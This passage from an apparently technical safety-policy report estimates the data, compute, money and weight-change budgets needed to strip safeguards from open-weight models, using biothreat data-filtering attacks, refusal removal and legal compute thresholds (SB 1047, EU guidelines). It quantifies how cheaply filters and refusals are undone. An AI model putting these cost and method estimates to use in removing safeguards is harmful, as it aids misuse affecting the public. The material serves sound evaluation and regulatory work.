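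Filtering a skill out of training made it harder to restore than removing it afterwards. Chess models that had never received the training signal for replies to check needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire the skill as models that had learned it and then lost it. Rathi and Radford's factor of 13 falls within this range. Restoring a filtered capability seems to take much more training than undoing its suppression, but much less than a new model needs.

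### Shares of pre-training and absolute amounts

A quantity of data can look large or negligible depending on what we divide it by. The 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* were about 0.055% of the model's pre-training tokens. Marosi and Antal contrast this with the 13% in their Rust experiment. By that comparison, O'Brien and colleagues may seem to have stopped the attack in *Deep Ignorance* far too early.

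But the two percentages count different things. All the text in the biology attack was about the target domain, while Rust makes up only about 0.22% of the corpus that Marosi and Antal used. The Rust text in their further training was therefore about 0.22% of 13%, or 0.03% of the model's training tokens. This is a smaller share of domain text than the biology attack used, so the order of the two results depends on whether we count all tokens or only those from the domain. The subjects, filters and tests differ too much for us to tell which domain is harder to restore.

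A falling share can also hide a rising amount:

*tokens needed = share × pre-training tokens*

Rathi and Radford trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on roughly 30 times as much text as the smallest. Unless the share of medical text needed fell more than 30-fold from the smallest model to the largest, the largest needed more medical text in total.

For an actor who has to find the material, the absolute amount matters, because the stock of relevant papers doesn't grow with the model. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model on 15 trillion tokens. A budget of 0.055% of that would allow 8 billion tokens of biothreat text, more than 50 times the distinct text in O'Brien's collection. The original 305 million tokens would be 0.002%. Percentages of the training data are useful for comparing safeguards on similar models, but a limit on what an actor can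 obtain should be an absolute number of distinct tokens from the domain.

### Genome models

Data filtering is also a safeguard for models that learn from biological sequences. Evo 2 works like a language model but predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans and then tested it on viral sequences it had not seen. The fine-tuned model predicted these better than the original did, and better than a copy fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria.

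The fine-tuned model also gained some ability to recognise variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity, although the fine-tuning data did not include that virus. It scored 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. This is a weak result, far from the ability to design a working virus, but it shows that specialist data can restore part of what a filter removed, and that data from a neighbouring field was a poorer substitute.

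### Who can obtain the material

Almost anyone can get published papers, public code and open sequence databases, although some collections require registration. Company laboratory records are available to employees, business partners and anyone who steals them. These records may include failed experiments, which journals rarely publish and which can save a newcomer a lot of time. Some states have access to classified records. A well-funded organisation can also assemble its own material, as OpenAI did to test gpt-oss.

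Domain data can also come from other models. O'Brien and colleagues used language models to pick out technical terms, label about 75,000 web documents and rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams, so a helper model can do much of the sorting and reformatting. It can supply missing knowledge only if it has that knowledge and will output it, in which case the actor may not need the filtered model. If testers let such a helper write the training data, their result may depend more on the helper than on the model they are testing.

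Training on text written by a model can also raise scores without adding accurate knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biothreat papers with false content, hoping that training on the rewritten papers would further reduce the filtered models' knowledge. The training often raised their scores instead. The researchers suspect that it made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit shortcuts in the test.

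### Does public data make the limit empty?

Most of the text that a developer filters out comes from the public web, where it remains available. One could argue that limited access to data therefore protects nothing, since anyone who can fine-tune a model can also download papers.

The usual reply is that someone has to find the right documents among hundreds of millions and discard the misleading ones. O'Brien and colleagues did not release the text that their filter removed, which makes sense only if a sorted collection is more useful than the same documents scattered across the web. WMDP cost $200,000, which suggests that sorting is expensive, but that sum also paid for the test questions and for subjects other than biology. Sorting is skilled labour, and its cost depends on who does it. It is getting cheaper as helper models improve, although O'Brien and colleagues' filter relied on papers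 that experts had already selected.

Another reply is that much practical knowledge is tacit, meaning that practitioners have never written it down. This is a good reason to doubt that any model trained on text can replace an experienced scientist, but a poor defence of filtering, because the unfiltered model lacks the same knowledge. Similarly, unpublished records might take a model beyond what it could do with all public text, but nobody needs them to undo a filter that removed only public text.

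The objection therefore refutes any claim that filtering makes public knowledge unrecoverable, but it doesn't show that recovery takes no effort. O'Brien's attack used published papers closely matched to the test, and the filtered models still resisted it. For a well-documented subject, the remaining barrier is the work of collecting and sorting the text and training on it. That may stop a casual user, but a patient and competent group can probably overcome it.

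### How to state a data budget

A data budget needs four entries:

*data budget = (source class, volume, curation hours, permitted helper models)*

The source class specifies whether the actor may use generic text, public specialist text, proprietary records or classified records. The volume should be the number of distinct domain tokens, with the number of passes given separately. The entry for curation hours should identify who does the curation, because a specialist can reject a misleading paper that a novice would keep. The entry for helper models should name them and specify whether they may only sort and reformat text or also write new material.

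Three of the experiments described above would have these entries:

| Experiment | Source class | Volume | Curation |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, biology | Public specialist papers | About 150 million distinct tokens, two passes | Experts selected the papers |
| Rathi and Radford, medicine | Public specialist papers | Less than 0.2% of pre-training tokens | None beyond choosing an existing collection |
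| Marosi and Antal, Rust | Ordinary training text | 13% of training tokens, about 0.2% of them Rust | None |

None of the three used a helper model to write the training text. Each result supports a claim only about actors with similar material. If a model withstands training on generic text, that is little evidence that it would withstand training by someone with specialist papers. Resistance to training on public papers is likewise little evidence of resistance to someone with unpublished laboratory records, if the capability depends on what those records contain.

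## Compute

The work of training a model grows with the size of the model and the amount of text. Training compute measures this work as a count of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, use it because it combines model size and amount of text in one number and because developers can estimate it fairly easily.

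### The formula and two worked cases

The usual estimate for a training run is:

*C ≈ 6 × N × D*

C is the compute in FLOP. N is the number of active parameters, meaning the weights used to process each token. D is the number of tokens the model trains on, counting repeats.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. When the model makes a prediction, each weight multiplies one number and the result is added to a running sum, which takes 2 operations. Training then works backwards through the network, calculating how the error depends on each layer's inputs, to continue to the layer below, and how it depends on the weights, to update them. Each calculation takes about 2 more operations. The estimate leaves out the work of relating tokens to one another, which is small unless the text is very long. The European Commission gives the same formula for large language models that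 use all their weights on every token, and accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%.

For 300 million tokens on a 7-billion-parameter model, the formula gives:

*6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP*

This is almost exactly the size of the biology attack in *Deep Ignorance*. The estimate can be checked against the hardware, because compute also equals the number of processors times their speed times the running time. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so the estimate implies that each performed about 100 trillion operations a second. That is plausible, since the Commission's examples give peak speeds of 300 and 989 trillion for two types of processor, and real training reaches only part of the peak.

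A sparse model sends each token through only some of its weights. With 32 billion active parameters, training on the same 300 million tokens takes about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 4.6 times as much as on the smaller model. If the sparse model has a trillion parameters in total, using that total in the formula would give a figure 31 times too high. But training still requires enough memory for all trillion parameters, about 2 terabytes at two bytes each, so a FLOP count understates how hard the job is.

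LoRA saves less compute than its small number of trained weights suggests. It skips computing updates for the frozen weights but still has to pass the error back through them, so training compute falls only from about 6 floating-point operations per weight per token to about 4. A limit on compute therefore hardly distinguishes LoRA from ordinary fine-tuning, although parameter-efficient training broke the TAR safeguard.

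Measuring the budget in compute avoids one problem with counting gradient steps, since dividing the same data into larger batches doesn't change the total compute. But compute doesn't account for the learning rate. Feng and colleagues' three runs with different learning rates used the same compute but had very different results.

### Absolute amounts and shares of the original training

A compute budget can be a fixed number of FLOP or a share of what the developer spent on the original training. When someone fine-tunes a model without changing its size, the 6 and the N cancel:

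*share = (6 × N × D_modification) ÷ (6 × N × D_original) = D_modification ÷ D_original*

A share of compute is thus equivalent to a share of training tokens, and it has the same weakness as a data budget stated as a percentage of pre-training. The budget grows with the compute used to train the model, but the resources of people who might misuse the model do not grow in proportion. One per cent of the compute for O'Brien's 6.9-billion-parameter model is about 2.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 1% is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 22,000 times as much.

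The European Commission defends a relative threshold by arguing that the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on the same text takes ten times the compute if the model has ten times as many parameters. This is a good argument for a threshold that rises with the number of parameters. But a relative threshold rises with the original training compute, which grows faster because developers usually train larger models on more text. If parameters and text both grow tenfold, the threshold grows a hundredfold, while the compute needed for the same modification grows only tenfold.

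One problem with a fixed amount of compute is that it becomes cheaper as hardware improves, so more people can afford it each year. Another is that it covers less text on a larger model. The 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP needed to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 300 million tokens would cover only about 2 million tokens on a model with a trillion active parameters. Training on fewer tokens may change the model less, but larger models may also learn more from each token. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their pre-training text to catch up.

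For claims about an adversary, a fixed amount of compute with a date attached is better, because it can correspond to hardware that somebody has. A share is more useful for comparing how well similar models resist modification.

### Two legal thresholds

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) was a bill that set thresholds in both operations and dollars. It would have required developers of very large models to assess whether the models could cause mass casualties or comparable harm. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million at "the average market price of cloud compute at the start of fine-tuning".

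The cost condition would have mattered only later, once compute prices fell. On a processor that reaches half of its peak of 989 trillion operations per second, 3 × 10²⁵ operations take about 17 million hours, which cost more than $10 million at any rental price above 60 cents an hour. Below that price, meeting the cost condition would have required more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The bill also let a state agency set a new compute figure from 2027, so its drafters evidently expected the fixed number to become outdated.

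Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes his veto message, in which he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations at all, or on a system's actual risks.

The European Commission's guidelines use a relative threshold. Someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The indicative criterion is that the modification used compute "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model". If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP when the original is a model with systemic risk (the category for the most advanced models) and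 a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

The guidelines date from 18 July 2025, and the European Commission's website still offered them in August 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates them to 18 July 2026, apparently by mistake. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. These powers include fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. According to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office expects to use its formal powers when talks with companies are not enough.

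### What the thresholds decide

Both thresholds determine who is responsible for a modified model. Under SB 1047, a person who exceeded the fine-tuning limits would have counted as a developer, with a developer's duties. Under the guidelines, a person who exceeds the one-third threshold becomes a provider. For most models, the new provider's documentation only has to cover the modification. The new provider of a modified systemic-risk model also has to notify the Commission and assess that model's risks.

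A threshold of this kind should be high, because imposing such duties on every company that adapts a model to its own documents would make little sense. The European Commission gives much the same reason in its FAQ and says that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold. According to the guidelines, few modifications are expected to reach it at present.

A capability budget has a different purpose, and using either threshold as one leads to mistakes. The most dangerous is to infer that smaller modifications leave a model's capabilities unchanged. The Commission expects a modification that uses as much compute as the threshold to cause a significant change, but this doesn't imply that a smaller one won't. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by compliance professionals, warn that the one-third criterion may miss modifications that use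 little compute but substantially alter a model's risks.

SB 1047 did not use its figure as a capability budget either. A separate part of the bill required developers to explain how they tested for the risks of "post-training modifications", a term that included the removal of safeguards and had no minimum compute. The final wording left a gap, though. The bill's duties extended to derivatives of covered models, including copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but the $10 million condition applied to these copies as well. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $500 was neither a covered model nor, on that ground, a derivative. The gap was probably an accident, because neither definition had a cost condition for fine-tuning in the version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed that June in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial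 Intelligence Models Act*.

The EU's fallback values show most clearly that its criterion can't define a capability. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the modifier knows the original figure and 3.3 × 10²⁴ if not. This fiftyfold difference may be reasonable when assigning duties, but the modifier's knowledge of that figure doesn't affect what the model can do after a given amount of training.

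In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) treat compute as a possible proxy for behavioural change that researchers would have to check against direct measurements of behaviour. They know of no technique for bounding how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model, and doubt that one will appear soon. The same amount of compute could also produce opposite results, because fine-tuning, as they point out, might make a model highly proficient in knowledge about weapons or make it forget that knowledge.

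### The thresholds on one large model

The next table applies these figures, and the 1% share that Anthropic chose in 2023, to a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The last two rows show attacks on much smaller models. The final row is an estimate based on the assumption that each of the 64 harmful examples in Hossain and colleagues' test had 1,000 tokens and that training went through them ten times.

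| Budget or attack | FLOP | Relative to 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| EU criterion, one third | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 33% |
| SB 1047 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 6% |
| 1% share | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1% |
| EU fallback value | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.7% |
| O'Brien and colleagues' biology attack, 6.9 billion parameters | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1 part in 40 million |
| Hossain and colleagues' removal of refusals, 70 billion parameters | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 part in 2 billion |

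Attacking the large model itself would take more compute. If it has a trillion active parameters, training it on the 64 examples in the same way would take about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of the 1% budget. Nobody has shown that 64 examples would be enough for such a model, but the attacker could use thousands of times as many and still be far below every threshold in the table.

For refusal training, it makes no difference whether the budget is 1%, 6% or 33%. The choice could matter for filtered knowledge. After further training equal to 13% of its original tokens, Marosi and Antal's model regained most of its missing ability to write Rust programs that compile. For the large model, 13% would be 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the SB 1047 figure but less than a third of the original training compute. If the Rust text alone had been enough, the share would have been about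 0.03%, which is within all four budgets. An attacker with well-chosen text may therefore need far less compute than one who resumes ordinary training.

For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the fixed SB 1047 threshold (3 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and the relative EU threshold (3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP) are nearly equal. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the EU threshold is more than five times the SB 1047 threshold.

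At that size, a one-third budget is enough to train a new model from scratch with 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 17 times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Even the 1% budget is enough to train O'Brien's small model about 220 times. If testers use that much compute on a modification and the model acquires a skill, they may have learned more about what the compute can do than about the original model.

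### What a small share can buy

Cheap modifications can do more than remove refusals. Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed published techniques for improving finished models, such as better prompting, tools and fine-tuning. To compare results from different tests, they used the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have had to multiply the original training compute to get the same improvement:

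*score(enhanced model trained with C) = score(plain model trained with gain × C)*

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some above 20, while fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. These figures are old and come from older models, and each gain applies to particular tasks. If a gain of 5 still held for some task, an enhanced model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would perform that task as well as an unenhanced model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

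In a newer estimate, Pistillo and Villalobos report that fine-tuning improves a language model's pre-training performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original compute. They proposed that American regulators count fine-tuning above 15% towards the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110 on AI, which Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. Their result is compatible with the 2023 survey, which Villalobos also worked on, despite the apparent conflict, because general performance can stay nearly constant while performance on one kind of task improves a lot. Pistillo and Villalobos also show three families of models whose test scores changed after fine-tuning with less than 10% of the training compute, including Minerva, which Google trained further on mathematics.

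The narrow gains matter more for a capability definition, since an adversary who wants help with one task has little reason to improve the model at everything else. Pistillo and Villalobos also caution that current estimates of compute savings come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them, so neither 1% nor 15% marks a known boundary in what fine-tuning can do.

### What compute leaves out

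A compute figure, like a step count, normally covers only the run that worked. Hossain and colleagues ran forty trials for each attack. The successful run of the biology attack would take 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and forty trials of that size would take about 5 × 10²⁰. The European Commission lets providers leave exploratory research, failed experiments with synthetic data, and model evaluations out of a model's cumulative compute. This is sensible for classifying the finished model, but a budget that describes the compute available to an adversary should include the whole search.

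The Commission also excludes the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, where a new model is trained on the parent's outputs. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model in such ways can reduce training compute by up to about a factor of ten. An attacker with a capable helper model could therefore stay within a small budget, because another developer had already spent much of the compute needed.

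A modification budget measured in training compute also omits run-time compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. A person could use the extra compute to get better answers or to search for prompts that overcome refusals, without changing the model's weights.

A compute figure doesn't measure the quality of the data or the skill of the person using it. In *Deep Ignorance*, training on generic text undid circuit breaking but not data filtering, so the same amount of compute can be enough to undo one safeguard but not another. A skilled attacker will also waste fewer training runs. Some changes, such as deleting the part of the network that produces refusals, need almost no training, so even a training-compute budget near zero allows them.

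## Money

An attacker with little skill can run more failed experiments, and one without good data can pay somebody to collect it. Because compute, data and labour can partly replace one another, a limit on one of them leaves an attacker free to spend more on the others. A money budget limits the total:

*cost = (processor-hours × rental price) + price of the data + (hours of work × wage)*

Money is also easier to compare with what real groups have. Hardly anyone could guess whether a small extremist group has access to 10¹⁹ FLOP, but it is reasonable to ask whether the group could raise $10,000. A research collaboration can spend much more. O'Brien and colleagues did all the pre-training for *Deep Ignorance* under a compute contract worth $476,000.

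### The price of one attack

The biology attack in *Deep Ignorance*, about 300 million tokens on a 7-billion-parameter model, needed an estimated 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Converting that into money takes two steps:

*time: (1.3 × 10¹⁹) ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) ≈ 32,500 seconds, or about 9 hours*

*price: 9 hours × $2.74 ≈ $25*

The assumed speed is about 40% of the peak of an H100, a widely rented Nvidia processor for training models. O'Brien and colleagues averaged 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per processor in pre-training, so the assumed speed is realistic for a well-organised job. The price comes from an index of actual rentals in mid-October, reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, the run would cost $32.

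An informal 2026 estimate for the same attack is about $200. Most of the difference comes from running time. The real attack took 17 hours on two H200s, which are newer and more expensive chips, so it used 34 processor-hours instead of the 9 in the calculation above. The trading platform Ornn put the price of an H200 at $4.56 an hour in September, as 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The cloud company Nebius charges $5.40 from October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

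| Basis | Processor-hours | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated time, H100, actual rentals | 9 | $2.74 | $25 |
| Calculated time, H100, Nebius | 9 | $4.50 | $41 |
| Real running time, H200, Ornn | 34 | $4.56 | $155 |
| Real running time, H200, Nebius | 34 | $5.40 | $184 |

The H200s ran at about a quarter of the assumed speed. Small batches or pauses for testing may have slowed them. The software may also have recomputed intermediate results to save memory, as it did in pre-training, where the researchers measured about 8.3 operations per parameter per token instead of 6.

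The price also depends on the date. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reviewed Ornn's data and found that H200 rents had risen 160% since January 2026. If the $4.56 reflects that rise, the same 34 hours cost about $60 at the start of the year.

All these figures cover the compute for one run. A search of forty runs, the number Hossain and colleagues used for each attack, would cost about $6,200 at Ornn's price. The papers used in the attack came from WMDP, whose datasets and tests cost about a thousand times the compute estimate. Anyone who can download the collection avoids that expense, but assembling a similar one for another subject may cost much of that amount.

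The $200 is the cost of one unsuccessful attack on the filtered models, not the price of removing the safeguard. A better attack might succeed for less, and more of the same training might still fail at $2,000.

### What a price hides

The same equipment costs some buyers far more than others. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, citing a Washington Post investigation, reports that sellers in Shenzhen asked $3 million to $3.4 million for a server that costs $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States. But this markup applies to buying the newest restricted hardware. SMM's *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again* puts the highest rent for an H100 in that region at 14.76 yuan (roughly $2.20) an hour, which is less than the American rate. A buyer's location could therefore multiply the cost of building a large cluster without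 affecting the cost of a 34-hour fine-tuning run.

Some purchases also attract attention. *倒卖B300*, in the business magazine 财经杂志, follows a middleman who spent two months in the Shenzhen server trade without closing a deal. He asked would-be buyers for business licences and transaction records, and some sent forgeries. Sellers worked through layers of middlemen partly because they feared that someone would report them. Renting on a large scale can also require government approval. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required data centres to get it before they give Chinese AI companies access to large groups of advanced chips (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*). These cases concern companies short of chips, not people planning an attack, but they show that a buyer who has the asking price may still be unable to buy, or to do so discreetly.

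Hiring experts also creates a risk of exposure, because any of them may report the project. If each of five specialists had an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Their total wages don't include that risk. An attacker who already has the skills avoids both the wages and the risk, so two groups with equal funds can differ greatly in what they can do without being caught.

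### Training from scratch as a ceiling

Nobody would pay more to remove a safeguard than to train an equivalent model without it. If an unprotected model of similar ability is already available, even that is too much. The attacker's real cost is therefore the cheapest of three routes:

*real cost = min(removing the safeguard, training a substitute, obtaining an unprotected model)*

Training one of O'Brien's models took about 15,600 hours of H100 time, which would cost about $43,000 at $2.74 an hour. No safeguard in a model of that kind can make an attack cost more than this, because the attacker could train a new model instead. The true limit is probably lower, because pre-training covers every subject in the corpus while an attacker needs only one.

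A 2026 argument about open-weight biology models combines this ceiling with falling costs, using two rates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 3 each year, and hardware performance per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.4. Together, these cut the cost of training by a factor of about 4.2 each year. Evo 2, a genome model, cost an estimated $10 million to train. With hardware gains alone, the cost of training such a model would stay above $100,000 for more than a decade, but with better algorithms as well, it would fall below that in a little over three years.

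Suppose that a safeguard has to keep out anyone with $10,000 for three years, while governments and laboratories prepare other defences. It must then cost more than $10,000 to remove at the end of that period, so today's cost has to be much higher:

*cost needed today = budget × (hardware rate × algorithmic rate)^years*

With the combined rate of 4.2, this gives $10,000 × 74, or roughly $700,000. With hardware progress alone, it gives $27,000. The choice of $10,000 is debatable, since someone who can pay for laboratory work and for weaponizing a pathogen can probably find another $10,000 for computing.

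The $700,000 is about sixteen times the cost of training O'Brien's model from scratch. No safeguard in such a model could meet the target, because if costs fall by a factor of 4.2 a year, training a replacement would cost less than $10,000 after about a year. The target makes sense only for models that are expensive to reproduce.

### A newer estimate of algorithmic progress

In December 2025 Epoch published a higher estimate of algorithmic progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test results from 179 models into one capability scale. They then modelled a model's capability C as

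*C = k × log(training compute) + b*

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k within families of Llama models that share a training recipe, and then measured how fast b rose among the leading models. Each year b rose by 0.297, and k was 0.168 on average, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. Their range runs from 1 to 50. When they looked at the models with the best algorithms for their compute, instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate was about 9.

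| Algorithmic progress per year | With hardware at 1.4 | Fall over three years | Cost needed today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low end) | 1.4 | 2.7 times | $27,000 |
| 3 (earlier estimate) | 4.2 | 74 times | $740,000 |
| 6 (central estimate) | 8.4 | 590 times | $5.9 million |
| 9 (best algorithms) | 12.6 | 2,000 times | $20 million |
| 50 (high end) | 70 | 343,000 times | $3.4 billion |

The required cost now ranges from the price of a car to billions of dollars. An error in the annual rate compounds, so doubling the rate multiplies the three-year figure by eight. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which is estimated from three families of four models each. Using Llama 2 alone gives a rate of 4 a year and a cost of $1.8 million, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20 a year and $220 million. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result. The high end of $3.4 billion reflects how weakly the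 data constrain the rate, and it would be a mistake to plan for it. But even by the central estimate, the original $700,000 is too low by a factor of eight.

The hardware rate is also unreliable, because an attacker pays the rental price, which depends on demand as well as engineering. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that the median hourly price of the newest chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Newer chips do more work per hour, so the price per operation did not necessarily rise by the same amount. But the median for chips released between 2020 and 2023 also rose, from $1.35 to $1.60. The mix of models and providers behind these medians can change from month to month. If rents stayed flat for three years and algorithms improved threefold a year, the required cost would be $270,000. But a chip shortage can end, and a safeguard that depends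 on expensive chips would then weaken.

### From cheaper training to cheaper removal

Epoch's rates describe how much less it costs to build a model of a given general ability. Removing a safeguard from a released model is a different job. The attacker inherits the old architecture and the old weights, so better architectures and better pre-training data don't make the job cheaper. For a fixed model, the compute cost of removal is roughly:

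*removal cost = 6 × N × D × price per FLOP*

The number of parameters, N, can't fall unless the attacker shrinks the model. Cheaper hardware lowers the last term. Algorithmic progress helps only if it reduces D, the number of tokens the attacker has to train on, through better fine-tuning methods or better-chosen data.

D could fall slowly for years or drop sharply within a week. Discovering a weakness like TAR's against parameter-efficient fine-tuning can cut the cost of removing a safeguard far more than a year of general progress. Ho and colleagues also warn that compute requirements might fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, and the biology attack used about 10¹⁹. The cost of breaking a particular safeguard is therefore unlikely to fall at the same rate as the cost of training frontier models.

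The 4.2 and 8.4 rates therefore apply properly to the ceiling. A safeguard that costs nearly as much to remove as the model cost to train will lose its value at about the general rate, because attackers will switch to training a substitute. The general rate is only a guess for safeguards far below the ceiling, as today's are, so testers need to measure how fast attacks on them improve. The biology attack, for example, used about 0.2% as many processor-hours as training the model.

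### Whether larger models cost more to unlock

A safeguard that costs little to remove from a small model might cost much more to remove from a large one. A simple way to express this is a power law, with R₀ as the removal cost at 7 billion parameters:

*R = R₀ × (N ÷ 7 billion)^p*

If a larger model needs the same amount of text, p is 1, because the compute per token grows in proportion to the model's size. If larger models learn more from each token, p is below 1. If the text needed grows in proportion to the model's size, p is 2. The next table gives the value of p at which a safeguard would keep out an attacker with $10,000 for three years.

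| Removal cost at 7 billion parameters | 70 billion, costs fall 1.4 a year | 70 billion, 4.2 a year | 700 billion, 1.4 a year | 700 billion, 4.2 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| $10,000 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Starting from $200, a 70-billion-parameter model needs a p above 2 even in the favourable case. The nearest evidence suggests that p is below 2, because in Rathi and Radford's experiments the amount of text needed to restore medical knowledge grew more slowly than the models did. Their 7,000-fold slowdown does not contradict this, because it describes learning from filtered data during pre-training, not the cost of teaching the model medicine afterwards.

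With p equal to 1, a model's size gives only modest protection. Training a model with a trillion active parameters on 300 million tokens would take 1,250 hours of H100 time at the assumed speed, or about $3,400. The real price would be higher, since the model would have to run across many processors at once, but a small company could easily afford it.

### How to state a money budget

A money budget needs five entries:

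*money budget = (amount, date, price basis, items included, period)*

SB 1047 priced fine-tuning at the average market rate for cloud compute when the work started. A usable price basis would also name the chip, the country and the type of contract. In December 2026, S&P Global Energy began publishing daily American rental prices for four Nvidia chips, with separate figures for on-demand and interruptible service, and a budget could refer to one of these. For an actor who can't rent on the open market, testers should use the price that actor would pay.

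A budget in money should cover failed runs as well as the successful one, and the definition should specify whether data, wages and equipment the actor already owns count towards the total. A suitable entry might be "$10,000 at October 2026 American rental prices for H100s, covering all training runs but not the attacker's own time, to hold for three years".

The required removal cost depends heavily on the period chosen. If costs fall by a factor of 4.2 each year, keeping out an attacker with $10,000 requires a removal cost today of $42,000 for one year and $13 million for five. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can choose a short period, test again each year and tighten its safeguards if attacks have become cheaper. A developer who publishes the weights can't recall them, so the period has to last until other defences are ready.

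## Size of the change to the weights

Examples, compute and money measure what someone puts into a modification. We can also measure how much the modification changes the weights. There are several ways to do this, and their results can differ by a factor of billions.

Euclidean distance treats the weights as the coordinates of a point and measures the straight line from the old point θ to the new point θ′:

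*distance = √( Σ (θ′ᵢ − θᵢ)² )*

Rank applies to the matrices that hold most of a model's weights. The rank of a change is the smallest r for which the change equals a matrix with r columns multiplied by a matrix with r rows. An arbitrary change to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix takes about 16.8 million numbers to record, but a change of rank one takes 8,192. LoRA fixes r before training starts.

The number of trained parameters is how many numbers training may adjust. The information in a change is the length, in bits, of its shortest description. The three changes in the table below move the weights of a 7-billion-weight model the same distance. The last column does not count the code that applies the change.

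| Change | Distance | Rank in each matrix it alters | Free parameters | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.001 to every weight | 84 | 1 | 1 | About 16 |
| Add or subtract 0.001 by coin toss | 84 | Full | 7 billion | 7 billion |
| Move one weight by 84 | 84 | 1 | 1 | About 50 |

A fifth measure ignores the weights and compares behaviour. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how differently the old and new models spread probability over outputs y, averaged over inputs x:

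*divergence = average over x of Σ p_old(y|x) × log₂( p_old(y|x) ÷ p_new(y|x) )*

Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests before a modification and 1% afterwards. If we count only whether it refuses, the divergence is 6.5 bits per harmful request. If one test input in 10,000 is harmful and the model treats the rest as before, the average across all inputs is 0.00065 bits. The result therefore depends on which inputs the tester picks. Testing only harmful requests makes the change visible, but a limit on divergence would then rule out the modifications that restore the capability. Divergence is useful for describing what a modification did, but it is a poor unit for a budget.

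### Distance depends on how a network is written

A network with two weights is enough to show what is wrong with distance:

*f(x) = w₂ × relu(w₁ × x)*

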